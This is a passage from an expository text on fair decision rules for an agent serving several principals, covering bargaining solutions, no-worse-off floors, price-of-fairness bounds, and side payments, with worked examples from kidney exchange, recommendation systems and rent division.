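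### Three or more principals

The Nash solution extends easily to larger groups, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can become inefficient. *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (Roth, 1979) gives an extreme example. Three principals have fallbacks of 0. One option is worth (0, 1, 1) to them and another (1, 0, 1), and the agent can also do nothing or choose by lottery. Each principal's largest gain is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky line runs through the outcomes that give all three the same gain.

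But the third principal's gain always equals the sum of the other two, so all three gains can be equal only if they are all zero. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is therefore to do nothing. This respects the floors, but nobody gains, whereas a fair coin toss between the two options would give (1/2, 1/2, 1). If the agent could throw utility away, the solution would be (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which is better than doing nothing but still gives the third principal half a unit less than the coin toss.

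No redefinition can keep all the properties of the two-person rule. In Roth's example, every efficient outcome gives the third principal a gain of 1. Suppose the set is enlarged to contain every combination of gains between 0 and 1 that totals at most 2. By symmetry and efficiency, each principal must then get 2/3. The added options don't change anyone's largest possible gain, but they reduce the third principal's gain by 1/3, which violates monotonicity.

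Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, restores efficiency and keeps a weaker form of monotonicity. The agent again measures each principal's gain as a fraction of that principal's largest gain. It makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Driesen describes an equivalent procedure for cases where principals can throw utility away. The agent raises all the fractions together until one or more can't go any higher, fixes those, and continues with the rest. In Roth's example, all three rise to 1/2, the first two stop, and the third continues to 1. The floors still hold because every principal starts at the fallback and no step lowers anyone's gain.

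### Unequal bargaining power

Sometimes one principal should count for more, for example because she paid most of the agent's costs. Anbarci and Sun credit Harsanyi and Selten (1972) with a version of the Nash solution for this purpose. It raises each gain to a power before multiplying. With a share *s* between 0 and 1 for Ana, the agent maximizes

(*x* − 4)ˢ (*y* − 4)¹⁻ˢ

over the outcomes that meet both floors. Equal shares give the ordinary Nash solution. According to Kıbrıs, these rules satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry.

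The table compares them with a weighted sum that uses the same shares as weights.

| Ana's share | Outcome with shares as exponents | Outcome with shares as weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (4.65, 6.34) | (3, 7) |
| 0.3 | (5.95, 5.82) | (8, 5) |
| 0.5 | (7.25, 5.3) | (12, 2) |
| 0.7 | (8, 5) | (12, 2) |
| 0.9 | (8.8, 4.4) | (12, 2) |
| 0.99 | (9.28, 4.04) | (12, 2) |

Even with 99 percent of the power, Ana can't push Ben down to his fallback. Each principal's implied weight is now their share divided by their gain, so if Ben has any share at all, his weight grows without limit as his gain approaches zero. If his share is zero, the agent maximizes Ana's gain within the floors, which leaves Ben with exactly 4.

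A designer can therefore use exponents to choose who benefits most without affecting who may be harmed, whereas weights in a fixed sum affect both. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also has unequal versions, which *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* (Driesen, 2016) extends from two people to larger groups.

### Which axioms the weighted sum fails

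The table compares the rules for two principals who can both gain, leaving aside ties in the sum.

| | Equal-weight sum | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Yes | No |
| Individual monotonicity | No | No | Yes |
| Floors | No | Yes | Yes |

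The equal-weight sum satisfies all of Nash's four axioms except scale invariance, and a sum with unequal weights also fails symmetry. By Nash's theorem, any rule that satisfies all four axioms meets the floors, so the equal-weight sum can breach a floor only because it depends on the units used to measure each principal's utility.

A rule can respect the floors without being scale invariant. Kıbrıs describes an egalitarian rule that gives everyone the same gain over the fallback, which for Ana and Ben means about (5.86, 5.86). This rule respects the floors but treats a unit for Ana as equal to a unit for Ben. Maximizing the plain sum subject to the floors does the same. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions avoid such comparisons, but their total is usually smaller than the best total within the floors.

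### What the guarantee covers

Both solutions protect principals only relative to the fallbacks the designer enters. If Ben had an outside offer worth 5.5 but the designer still entered 4 as his fallback, Ben would be better off without the agent, because he would get only 5.3 from the Nash solution or 5.43 from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

An accurate fallback may also be too low a standard. Diskin and Felsenthal (2007), in *Individual rationality and bargaining*, argue that a rational person shouldn't accept less than the worst they could get from any efficient agreement. Bea gets at least a third of the broccoli in every efficient division, because Abe doesn't want that third, so on this view her baseline should be a third rather than nothing. The change makes no difference for Ana and Ben, since R gives Ana less than her fallback and P gives Ben less than his.

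The guarantee also covers only expected utility. When the Nash lottery lands on R, which happens 15 percent of the time, Ana gets 3 and would have been better off without the agent. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, this happens about 21 percent of the time. Nash accepted such results, noting that a fair bargain might be a lottery to decide which of the two people gains.

If the designer excludes P and R so that the floors also hold after the lottery, both solutions choose Q. Ben then gets 5, slightly less than either lottery would give him in expectation.

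## How much total welfare do floors cost?

With equal weights and no floors, Ana and Ben's agent follows P, for a total of 14. The best total that meets both floors is 13.33, so protecting Ben with a floor lowers the total by 0.67. Bargaining solutions lower it further, to 12.55 for Nash and 12.36 for Kalai–Smorodinsky. This additional loss comes from dividing the gains more evenly once both principals are protected.

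| | Outcome | Total | Total gain over the fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no floors | (12, 2) | 14 | 6 |
| Equal weights with floors | (9.33, 4) | 13.33 | 5.33 |
| Nash | (7.25, 5.3) | 12.55 | 4.55 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.93, 5.43) | 12.36 | 4.36 |

These figures are net losses. When the floors move the agent from P to the lottery between P and Q, Ana loses 2.67 and Ben gains 2, so total welfare falls by 0.67.

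How much floors reduce total welfare also depends on the weights. If Ana's weight is 0.4, which is inside the safe range, the agent follows Q with or without floors, so they don't reduce the total. The Nash solution appears to lose a lot of welfare only because the table weights Ana's and Ben's units equally. With the weights the Nash solution implies, 2 for Ana and 5 for Ben, its outcome scores 41 and P scores 34. These figures measure lost welfare only if Ana's and Ben's utilities are in comparable units.

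### Why the percentages vary

A loss of 0.67 is 4.8 percent of the total under P, which is 14, but 11.1 percent of the 6 that P adds to what Ana and Ben would have without the agent. The next table gives both percentages for each loss. For the two bargaining solutions, it compares the total with the highest total the floors allow.

| | Counting from zero | Counting from the fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
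| Meeting the floors | 4.8% | 11.1% |
| Going on to the Nash solution | 5.9% | 14.7% |
| Going on to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 7.3% | 18.3% |

The percentages in the middle column mean little, because the zero on each scale is arbitrary. If Ana and Ben each added 100 to all their utilities, P would total 214 and the floors would reduce total welfare by 0.3 percent, although nothing about the situation would have changed. Percentages measured from the fallbacks don't have this problem. They are also more useful, because they measure how much of the agent's benefit the principals give up.

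Even these percentages depend on the units. If Ben doubles his numbers, equal weights select Q, and the floors cost nothing.

### Meeting the floors can cost almost everything

There is no general limit on the share by which floors can reduce total welfare. Suppose that in the earlier choice, the mutual gain is still worth (1, 1) but the lopsided option is worth (*K*, −*K*/2), both measured from the fallbacks. If *K* is greater than 4, the agent without floors chooses the lopsided option, for a total of *K*/2.

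With floors, the agent can use the lopsided option only as part of a lottery. If the agent chooses that option with probability *p*, the second principal's expected welfare is (1 − *p*) − *pK*/2, which is zero when *p* = 2/(*K* + 2). The first principal's expected welfare is then 3*K*/(*K* + 2), which is also the expected total.

| *K* | Total without floors | Total with floors | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
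| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 100 | 50 | 2.94 | 94.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2.99 | 99.4% |

However large *K* is, the total with floors stays below 3. Under the mutual gain, the first principal has one unit and the second has one unit to spare above its floor. Trading away that spare unit through the lopsided option can give the first principal just under two more units.

The loss here depends as much on the harm to the second principal as on the gain to the first. If the lopsided option were worth (*K*, −1) instead, the agent could choose it half the time, and the floors would reduce total welfare by less than half.

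A designer can therefore limit the cost by comparing two policies. Suppose the policy with the highest total leaves no principal more than *h* below the fallback, while another policy leaves every principal at least *s* above it. Let *T* be the total gain under the first policy and *S* the total gain under the second. Following the first policy with probability *s*/(*s* + *h*) and the second otherwise meets every floor. The share of the total gain lost is then at most

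*h*/(*s* + *h*) × (1 − *S*/*T*).

For Ana and Ben, P leaves Ben 2 below his fallback and Q leaves him 1 above it. P's total gain is 6 and Q's is 5. The formula gives a welfare loss of 2/3 × 1/6, or 11.1 percent, which matches the actual loss. The loss is limited mainly because Q's total gain is close to P's.

### The price of fairness

The further cost of a bargaining solution does have general limits. Bertsimas and colleagues define the price of fairness as the share of the highest possible total that a fair solution gives up:

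price of fairness = (highest total − total under the fair solution) / highest total.

They calculate how large it can get for two solutions. One is proportional fairness, which extends the Nash solution to any number of principals. The other is max-min fairness, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for two principals and Imai's extension of it for larger groups. Their main result needs three assumptions:

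- No feasible outcome gives anyone a negative utility.
- The feasible set is convex and compact.
- The highest utility available to each principal is the same, and we can call it 1.

Their Nash solution maximizes the product of the utilities themselves, so it treats zero as everyone's fallback. Together with the first assumption, this means that every feasible outcome already meets every floor. For Ana and Ben, the highest total in the formula would therefore be the best total within the floors, and P would not count. A designer can't infer from a low price of fairness how much total welfare is lost by meeting the floors.

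Bertsimas and colleagues prove that, with *n* principals, proportional fairness loses at most 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n* of the maximum total welfare, and max-min fairness loses at most 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)². With two principals, these limits are 8.6 percent and 11.1 percent. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) lowers the two-principal limit for proportional fairness to (2 − √3)/4, or 6.7 percent, and shows that it cannot be lowered further.

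| Principals | Nash, 2011 limit | Nash, tight limit | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 30% | 44.4% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 81% | 96.1% |

The 6.7 percent comes from the straight line that the Nash solution's implied weights define. In the worst case, this line runs along the edge of the feasible set, and its equation is *tx* + *y* = 1. Here *x* and *y* are the two principals' gains, *x* can't exceed 1, and *t* is between 1/2 and 1. The Nash solution is then (1/(2*t*), 1/2), and the highest total is at (1, 1 − *t*).

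If *t* is 1, every outcome on the edge totals 1, so the Nash solution loses nothing. If *t* is 1/2, the Nash solution is (1, 1/2), which already has the highest total. The loss is largest when *t* is √3 − 1, about 0.73. The Nash solution is then (0.68, 0.5), which totals 1.18, while (1, 0.27) totals 1.27.

Max-min fairness loses the largest share of total welfare when *t* is 1/2. It gives each principal 2/3, for a total of 1.33, while the feasible point (1, 1/2) totals 1.5. On the same feasible set, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also loses 11.1 percent of the maximum total, and the Nash solution loses nothing.

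To compare Ana and Ben's case with these limits, we have to measure each principal's gain as a fraction of the largest gain that principal can get within the floors, which is 5.33 for Ana and 2.6 for Ben. Q then has the highest total, 1.135. The Nash solution totals 1.109 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution 1.099, losses of 2.2 and 3.2 percent. Meeting the floors doesn't lower the total on these scales, because P totals only 0.73.

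### When one principal has more to gain

The losses of 2.2 and 3.2 percent are much smaller than the losses of 14.7 and 18.3 percent on the original scales, although the outcomes are the same. On the original scales, Ana's largest gain is 5.33 and Ben's is 2.6, so the limits for equal maximum gains don't apply. Under the limits Cao and colleagues give for unequal maximum gains, each solution can lose up to 25.6 percent.

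The worst case here is a straight edge from (5.33, 0) to (0, 2.6). The highest total is 5.33, with everything going to Ana. Both bargaining solutions fall at the midpoint, where each principal gets half of their largest gain, for a total of 3.97. If Ben's largest gain were tiny compared with Ana's, the midpoint would lose nearly half of the highest total. With *n* principals, the fraction lost can approach 1 − 1/*n* when one principal has a great deal to gain and the others have very little.

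The relevant limit depends on what the utilities measure. Cao and colleagues point out that rescaling is harmless if utilities only describe each person's preferences. But sometimes the units have a meaning of their own, as with money, minutes of delay or years of healthy life. If an agent gives up a million dollars for one principal so that another can gain a thousand, the total falls by $999,000, even if each principal gets half of their largest possible gain.

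### Larger groups and indivisible choices

The limits rise with the number of principals because serving one principal can use resources that could have served many others. Bertsimas and colleagues illustrate this with a communication network of three links joined end to end, each able to carry one unit. Three customers each use one link, and two others send data across all three.

An operator who maximizes the total gives a full unit to each of the three short-distance customers and nothing to the two long-distance ones, for a total of 3. Max-min fairness gives all five customers 1/3, for a total of 1.67, which is 44.4 percent less. The Nash solution gives 0.6 to each short-distance customer and 0.2 to each long-distance one, for a total of 2.2, which is 26.7 percent less. If every customer's fallback is zero, no-worse-off floors don't reduce the total, because the long-distance customers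 can get nothing and still be no worse off than their fallback. The losses under max-min fairness and the Nash solution come entirely from giving those customers a share.

The loss in real cases can be much smaller than the theoretical worst case. In the air traffic study, cutting every airline's delay equally on May 13 would have saved 8.5 percent less than the best schedule. The worst-case loss for four principals under max-min fairness is 36 percent, even when everyone's maximum gain is the same.

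None of these limits hold without lotteries. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a decision-maker who can give everything to one of two people or split it between them, but splitting destroys most of the value. Suppose the whole is worth 1 to whoever gets it and half is worth only 0.01. Both solutions choose the split, for a total of 0.02, which is 98 percent below the best possible total. Tossing a coin for the whole would give each person an expected 0.5 and keep the total at 1, but one person would end up with nothing.

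### Kidney exchange

Many patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate one but isn't compatible with them. In a kidney exchange, two or more such patient–donor pairs swap donors so that each patient gets a compatible kidney. Ashlagi and Roth (2014), in *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange*, study what happens when hospitals enter their pairs in a shared pool and a clearinghouse looks for the largest possible number of transplants. (Alvin Roth is also the author of the theorem that derives the Nash solution from strict floors.)

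Here the clearinghouse is the agent and the hospitals are its principals. A hospital's utility is the number of its own patients who get a transplant, and its fallback is the number of transplants it could arrange among its own pairs.

A hospital can lose transplants by joining a clearinghouse. Suppose hospital A has two patient-donor pairs that could swap with each other. The clearinghouse finds a three-way exchange between one of these pairs and two pairs from hospital B, and chooses it because three transplants are better than two. Hospital A then gets one transplant instead of two. If the clearinghouse respects hospital A's floor, it can arrange only two transplants in total.

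If each exchange can involve only two pairs, floors never reduce the number of transplants. The clearinghouse can start from the swaps that hospitals could arrange internally and always reach the maximum by changing who swaps with whom, without dropping any patient who already had a match. Floors can reduce the number of transplants when the clearinghouse can also arrange exchanges among three or more pairs.

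If an exchange can involve up to *k* pairs, and *k* is at least 3, the floors can reduce the number of transplants to 1/(*k* − 1) of the maximum. For *k* = 3, suppose a hospital has three pairs that can all exchange with one another, but two of them could each join a separate exchange with two pairs from other hospitals. Those two exchanges would make six transplants, but the first hospital would get only two of them. The clearinghouse can give it the three it could have arranged alone only by keeping its pairs together, which leaves the other four patients without transplants. The floor gives this hospital one more transplant and the others four fewer, so the total falls by half, to three. A lottery can't help, because the hospital can never get more than the three transplants it could arrange alone.

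Ashlagi and Roth prove that the loss can't be greater than this if the clearinghouse keeps adding exchanges as long as it can. Any exchange in the best plan must then share a pair with some exchange in the plan that respects the floors, since otherwise the clearinghouse could add it.

Their simulations produced very different results. They generated random patients and donors using U.S. blood-type frequencies, gave each hospital an average of 10 pairs, and allowed exchanges among up to three pairs. They also simulated a pool without floors in which every hospital first matches as many of its own pairs as it can and enters only the rest. The table shows the average number of transplants, including those that hospitals arrange internally.

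| Hospitals | No floors, all pairs entered | Floors, all pairs entered | No floors, hospitals withhold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.44 | 51.72 | 44.79 |
| 12 | 64.19 | 63.44 | 55.26 |
| 14 | 76.72 | 75.89 | 66.18 |
| 16 | 88.81 | 88.08 | 76.89 |

With 16 hospitals, floors reduce the number of transplants by 0.73, or 0.8 percent. If there are no floors and the hospitals respond by withholding pairs, the withholding reduces the number by 11.92, or 13.4 percent. The comparison between 14 and 13.33 for Ana and Ben leaves out this kind of loss, because it assumes that Ben keeps using the agent even when it makes him worse off. If principals can leave or hold something back, the agent may never achieve the total calculated without floors.

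Hospitals do withhold pairs. The director of one exchange network told the researchers that "competing matches at home centers is becoming a real problem." But the simulated hospitals withhold every pair they can match themselves, and Ashlagi and Roth list other reasons for low participation, including paperwork, inconsistent medical tests and the cost of testing donors. The 13.4 percent is therefore better read as the loss if all hospitals withheld pairs this way than as an estimate of the loss that the lack of floors was causing at the time.

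Floors may also not be enough to stop hospitals from withholding pairs. A hospital can hold back an easily matched pair, wait to see which of its other patients the clearinghouse leaves out, and then match that pair with one of them itself. Ashlagi and Roth propose a lottery that gives a hospital's hard-to-match patients better odds if the hospital also enters its easily matched pairs. In their simulations, hospitals never gained by withholding under this rule.

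They also prove that floors reduce the number of transplants only slightly in almost every large pool, provided that no hospital is too large. Simulations suggest that hospitals with up to at least 70 pairs are small enough. A large pool contains many pairs with the same combination of blood types, so when the clearinghouse reserves a transplant for one hospital's patient, it usually displaces a similar patient from another hospital and the total stays the same.

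Most of the remaining loss comes from pairs in which the patient has blood type AB and the donor has type O. Type O kidneys suit patients of every blood type, and in the best plan each of these pairs makes a three-way exchange possible. To meet a hospital's floor, the clearinghouse may have to use the pair in a two-way exchange instead, so one fewer patient gets a transplant. Such pairs make up about 1 percent of the pool, so the loss is also about 1 percent. The result holds even if each hospital is guaranteed a transplant for every individual patient it could have matched alone.

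The theorem's main weakness is its assumption that most patients are compatible with a fair number of donors. Actual pools contain many patients whose immune systems would reject almost any kidney, partly because hospitals keep the patients who are easier to match for themselves. Ashlagi and Roth acknowledge that their large-pool model is a poor approximation for these hard-to-match patients, so the 1 percent figure may not apply to such patients.

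### Floors and experimentation

Floors can reduce total welfare more when an agent has to learn which options are good. For example, a navigation app can measure congestion on a road only if somebody drives on it. The driver who tries it may lose time, while later drivers benefit from the information.

*Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) models a system that recommends one option to each of a long line of users. Each option has a fixed reward, which the system learns only after someone tries it. Without the system, every user would choose the default, the option with the highest expected reward at the outset. The users are the principals, and each user's fallback is the reward from the default.

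The paper compares two guarantees, both based on what the system knows when it makes the recommendation:

- **Ex-ante individual rationality.** The system may choose the recommendation by lottery, and the lottery's expected reward must be at least as high as the default's.
- **Ex-post individual rationality.** Every option that the system might recommend must have an expected reward at least as high as the default's.

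The ex-post guarantee still allows bad luck, because an untried option can turn out worse than expected.

Suppose the default's reward is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 30. A second option ranges from 0 to 20 and a third from 0 to 10, so their average rewards are 10 and 5. The first user tries the default and gets 8. Under the ex-post guarantee, the system may now recommend the second option but not the third. Under the ex-ante guarantee, it may use a lottery between the two with up to a 40 percent chance of the third, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.

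If someone tries the second option and gets 14, the system can experiment more. It can recommend the third option with a probability of up to 2/3 and the second otherwise, because the lottery is still worth 8 on average. If the default had turned out to be worth more than 10, the system could not have experimented under either guarantee.

To measure the cost, Bahar and colleagues compare the average reward with and without the guarantees when the line of users is very long. Without them, the system can try everything once and then recommend the best option forever. If there are *K* options and rewards go up to *H*, the average without guarantees can be at least

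*H*(1 − *e*^(−*K*/*H*))

times the best average under the ex-ante guarantee.

In the example that proves this, the default always gives a reward of 1. Each other option gives *H* with a probability slightly below 1/*H* and otherwise gives nothing, so its average reward is slightly less than 1. Even the ex-ante guarantee rules out every experiment, so all users get 1 forever. With 10 options and a top reward of 10, a system without the guarantee would probably find an option that gives 10, and its long-run average would be about 6.5.

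The ex-post guarantee can reduce the average much further. Suppose the default turns out to yield 1 and another option always yields 2. Under the ex-ante guarantee, the system can combine the option that yields 2 with the risky ones and eventually try them all. Under the ex-post guarantee, it can never recommend a risky option. With many options, the average under the ex-ante guarantee can be about (*H* + 2)/3 times the average under the ex-post guarantee.

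The ex-ante guarantee reduces average reward far less if all the options have similar prospects. Suppose every reward is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *H*, except that the default is very slightly better on average. Bahar and colleagues show that the average reward without guarantees is then at most about 8/7 times the average with the ex-ante guarantee, so the guarantee reduces it by at most about 12.5 percent.

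Half of the time, the default's reward is below *H*/2, the average reward of the untried options. The system can then try everything and, with many options, will find one whose reward is close to *H*. The other half of the time, it has to stay with the default, whose reward then averages 3*H*/4. The overall average is therefore 7*H*/8, compared with nearly *H* without the guarantee.

The loss in total welfare also depends on when the guarantee applies. In the example where the default always pays 1, suppose 1,000 users join the line in random order and don't know their places. Without any restriction on experiments, each user has at most a 0.9 percent chance of being one of the nine who try something new, and expects a reward of about 6.5. A floor on what users expect before they know their places would therefore not reduce total welfare. The guarantee in *Fiduciary Bandits* is stricter because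 it also protects a user whose turn has already come.

### Why the worst cases are so much worse

The simulations and the uniform rewards describe average losses, whereas each worst case is a single situation constructed to make the loss as large as possible. In these constructions, unlike in most of the milder cases, the principal who needs protection gets no more than their floor under any acceptable policy.

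This means *s* is zero in the formula for comparing two policies, so the agent can't include the most productive policy in any lottery. The hospital with three pairs can never get more than its fallback of three. When the default is worth 1 to the next user and every other option is worth slightly less, no lottery is worth more than 1 to that user.

In the simulations, the best plan usually gives hospitals more transplants than their floors require. In a pool of two hospitals, it gives each about 3.5 transplants on average, so a typical hospital couldn't arrange more than that alone. In a pool of 16, the average is about 5.5, which leaves a margin of around two transplants per hospital. The best plan will therefore often meet most of the floors, and because many patients are similar, meeting the rest reduces the total number of transplants very little.

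With uniform rewards, the guarantee reduces total welfare only slightly, even though users often have no surplus to give up. It prevents experiments only when the default is already good, so the system can't improve on it by much. In the formula, *S* is close to *T*.

The worst cases also depend on floors that the best policy only just misses. If each risky option is worth 0.999 on average, lowering the floor from 1 to 0.999 lets the system try all of them, and the long-run average rises from 1 to about 6.5. If the hospital with three pairs accepted two transplants instead of three, the total would double. The shadow price of such a floor is very high, so a designer who calculates it will at least know that a small concession from one principal would greatly benefit the others.

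## Can side payments remove the conflict?

P gives Ana 8 more than her fallback and leaves Ben 2 below his, so she can afford to compensate him. If the agent follows P and Ana pays Ben 5, both end up with 7. Both floors hold, the total is still 14, and the agent doesn't need a lottery.

This arrangement requires transferable utility, which means that the principals can pass some good, usually money, between them, and that each unit of it is worth the same to everyone. If a dollar is worth one unit on both Ana's and Ben's scales, a payment between them changes how they divide their total utility but not its size.

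Any payment from 2 to 8 dollars meets both floors. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give (7, 7), because each principal can now gain at most 6 while the other stays at the fallback. The total stays at 14, whereas without payments these solutions reduced it to 12.55 and 12.36, respectively.

Money also helps with the choice of units. If a dollar were worth only half a unit to Ben, his values in dollars would be twice his original numbers, and the agent should follow Q. The prices Ben is willing to pay can show whether to double his numbers, which his choices among lotteries can't.

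According to lecture notes on edX, if each person's utility is the value of what they get plus their money, and they can go into debt without limit, an outcome is Pareto-efficient exactly when it has the largest unweighted total. Q is therefore no longer efficient when a dollar is worth one unit to each principal. The agent can switch from Q to P and have Ana pay Ben 3.5, which gives (8.5, 5.5) instead of (8, 5). Ben can then gain from the upgrade that made P available, which pushed him below his fallback when there were no payments.

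### The unweighted total decides

In *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2011) study software agents that trade indivisible resources. A deal changes who holds what, and the agents may also make payments that add up to zero. They call a deal individually rational if some set of payments leaves everyone whose holdings change better off and nobody else worse off. They prove that such payments exist exactly when the deal raises the unweighted total of utilities.

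For the proof, suppose everyone gains more than they pay. Then the total gain must exceed the total of the payments, which is zero. Conversely, if the total gain is positive, let each party pay their own gain minus an equal share of the total gain, or receive money if this amount is negative. The payments add up to zero, and each party ends up ahead by an equal share of the total gain.

Moving from no agent to P, Ana gains 8 and Ben loses 2. Their total rises by 6, so an equal share is 3 each. Ana pays Ben 8 − 3 = 5, which leaves him with −2 + 5 = 3.

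Floors require only that no principal ends up worse off, so side payments can meet them all if the total payoff doesn't fall. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) proves that, in a group of industrial plants, balanced payments can leave every plant no worse off if the joint plan costs no more in total than the status quo.

With unlimited payments, floors therefore never reduce the highest total if at least one policy meets them. That policy's total is at least the sum of the fallbacks, so the highest total is too. Without payments, floors eliminated more than 99 percent of the total when the agent could give one principal 1,000 at a loss of 500 to the other. With payments, the first principal can pay the other 500 and keep the rest.

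Endriss and colleagues also prove that any series of individually rational deals eventually reaches the highest total, because each deal raises the total and there are finitely many allocations. But the parties may need to make large deals. In one of their examples, a seller values two items at 7 together, and at 2 and 3 separately. A buyer values them at 8 together and 3 each. Selling both for 7.5 benefits both parties. Selling either one alone lowers the total from 7 to 6 or 5, so no price would benefit both parties, and they would make no deals if they traded only one item at a time.

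### Unequal weights

The lemma concerns the unweighted total. If Ana's weight is 2 and Ben's is 1, every dollar that Ben pays Ana raises the weighted sum by 1. If payments are unlimited, no policy maximizes the weighted sum, because another dollar would always raise it. If Ben has only 20 dollars, the agent transfers all 20 to Ana.

With unlimited payments, the weighted sum has a maximum only when the weights are equal, and every division of the 14 then gives the same sum. Equal weights, which were just outside the safe range without payments, are now the only safe weights, but the designer still has to specify the payment separately.

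Floors limit the transfers. With weights of 2 and 1, the agent follows P and has Ana pay Ben just 2, for an outcome of (10, 4). If Ben has the larger weight, the agent still follows P, but Ana pays 8 and the outcome is (4, 10). The weights no longer affect the policy, only who gets the surplus, and even a tiny difference in weight gives one principal all of it.

Economists who combine money with unequal weights have to deal with this. In *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution*, Kang and Watt (2024) define a person's welfare weight as the social value of giving that person one unit of money. They rule out lump-sum cash payments to consumers to study in-kind help, such as public housing. Another approach is to allow payments but leave them out of the weighted sum, which can produce a strange result.

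### A regulator with a balanced budget

*Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator who can tax and subsidize people or firms but can't control what they do. Total subsidies must always equal total taxes. The regulator picks a target outcome that maximizes a measure of social welfare, such as a weighted sum of payoffs before taxes and subsidies. Once taxes and subsidies are included, everyone must do at least as well as at a baseline, such as the outcome without regulation.

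Yan and colleagues prove that a balanced set of payments meets these floors if and only if each party *i* receives

*η*ᵢ(*W* − *W*₀) + *b*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ.

Here *f*ᵢ is the party's payoff at the target before payments, and *b*ᵢ is its baseline payoff. *W* and *W*₀ are the unweighted totals at the target and the baseline, and *W* can't be lower than *W*₀. The shares *η*ᵢ are zero or positive and add up to 1. The payment brings each party to its baseline payoff, then adds its share *η*ᵢ of the surplus, *W* − *W*₀.

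In their example, two parties choose actions *x*₁ and *x*₂, and their payoffs are

*f*₁ = −(*x*₁ − 4)² − *x*₂² + 2*x*₁*x*₂

*f*₂ = −(*x*₂ − 4)² − 2*x*₁*x*₂.

Without regulation they settle at (4, 0), where neither can gain by changing only its own action. (This is a Nash equilibrium, which is different from the Nash bargaining solution.) Their payoffs there are 0 and −16. The highest possible total is −8, at (4, 2), so they have a surplus of 8 to share.

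With only two parties, one party's tax is the other's subsidy, which limits the outcomes the regulator can support as efficient equilibria. At least one party's action must maximize the unweighted total, given the other's action. In the example, *x*₁ must be 4 or *x*₂ must be 2. The following table gives the best target for three pairs of weights.

| Weights | Target actions | Payoffs before payments | Total | Surplus |
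|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | (4, 2) | 12 and −20 | −8 | 8 |
| 2/3 and 1/3 | (5, 2) | 15 and −24 | −9 | 7 |
| 2/7 and 5/7 | (1.17, 2) | −7.31 and −8.69 | −16 | 0 |

In the last row, the second party has priority. It does better when *x*₁ is low, so the regulator lowers *x*₁. With *x*₂ at 2, the weighted sum would be highest at *x*₁ = 1, but the unweighted total there is −17, which is 1 below the baseline total of −16. No payments could then bring both parties back to their baselines, so the regulator has to stop at about 1.17, where the total is −16.

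Before payments, the second party has gained 7.31 and the first has lost 7.31, so the second must pay its whole gain to the first, and both end up where they started. With equal weights, each could have gained 4. Yan and colleagues call this the agent priority paradox. In this example, it happens whenever the second party has more than about 71 percent of the weight. Giving the first party priority also shrinks the surplus, but never below 4.

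The paradox arises because the weighted sum ignores the payments. In the last row, the weighted sum rises from −11.4 at the baseline to −8.3, even though nobody ends up better off. A regulator who counted payments would choose (4, 2) and give the second party the entire surplus of 8. A regulator who wants to favor one party does better to choose the outcome with the highest unweighted total and then give that party a larger share of the surplus.

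Yan and colleagues find the same effect in a simulated market with four competing firms. With unequal weights, every firm's profit returns to its baseline, but all four prices rise, and the first firm's price goes from 3.26 to 4.23. Customers have no floors in this model, so nothing compensates them for the higher prices.

Even the best-connected parties can need compensation. In a network of firms that lower one another's costs through partnerships, maximizing the unweighted total can leave the firms with the most partners worse off before side payments. If the cost savings are small enough, a firm with 10 partners loses when those partners average fewer than five partners each.

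### A lottery as the fallback

If the principals don't agree on payments, they may face a lottery instead of a fixed outcome. *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare* (Babaioff and Feige, 2019) discusses three students who share an apartment and split the rent equally. Without payments, they would choose rooms in random order. Babaioff and Feige propose assigning the rooms to maximize total value, then using payments to ensure that no student does worse than their expected value from that lottery.

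Suppose the rooms are worth these amounts in dollars to the students:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Student 2 | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Student 3 | 0 | 400 | 600 |

If the students choose in random order, Student 3 always gets Room 3, and the other two each have an even chance of getting Room 1. The best assignment gives each student the room with the same number. In such cases, students often use envy-free payments, which ensure that nobody would prefer someone else's room and payment.

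| | Random order | Envy-free payments | Babaioff and Feige's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 500 | 433 | 550 |
| Student 2 | 500 | 433 | 550 |
| Student 3 | 600 | 833 | 600 |
| Total | 1,600 | 1,700 | 1,700 |

The envy-free payments are fair by one standard, but they violate the floors because they leave Students 1 and 2 worse off than the random order would. Student 3, meanwhile, receives 233 dollars for taking the room she would have had anyway.

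Babaioff and Feige also set upper limits. No person or group may end up with more than their best available option would give them. Student 3 can't get more than 600 from any room, so she receives no payment, and the other two split the gain of 100.

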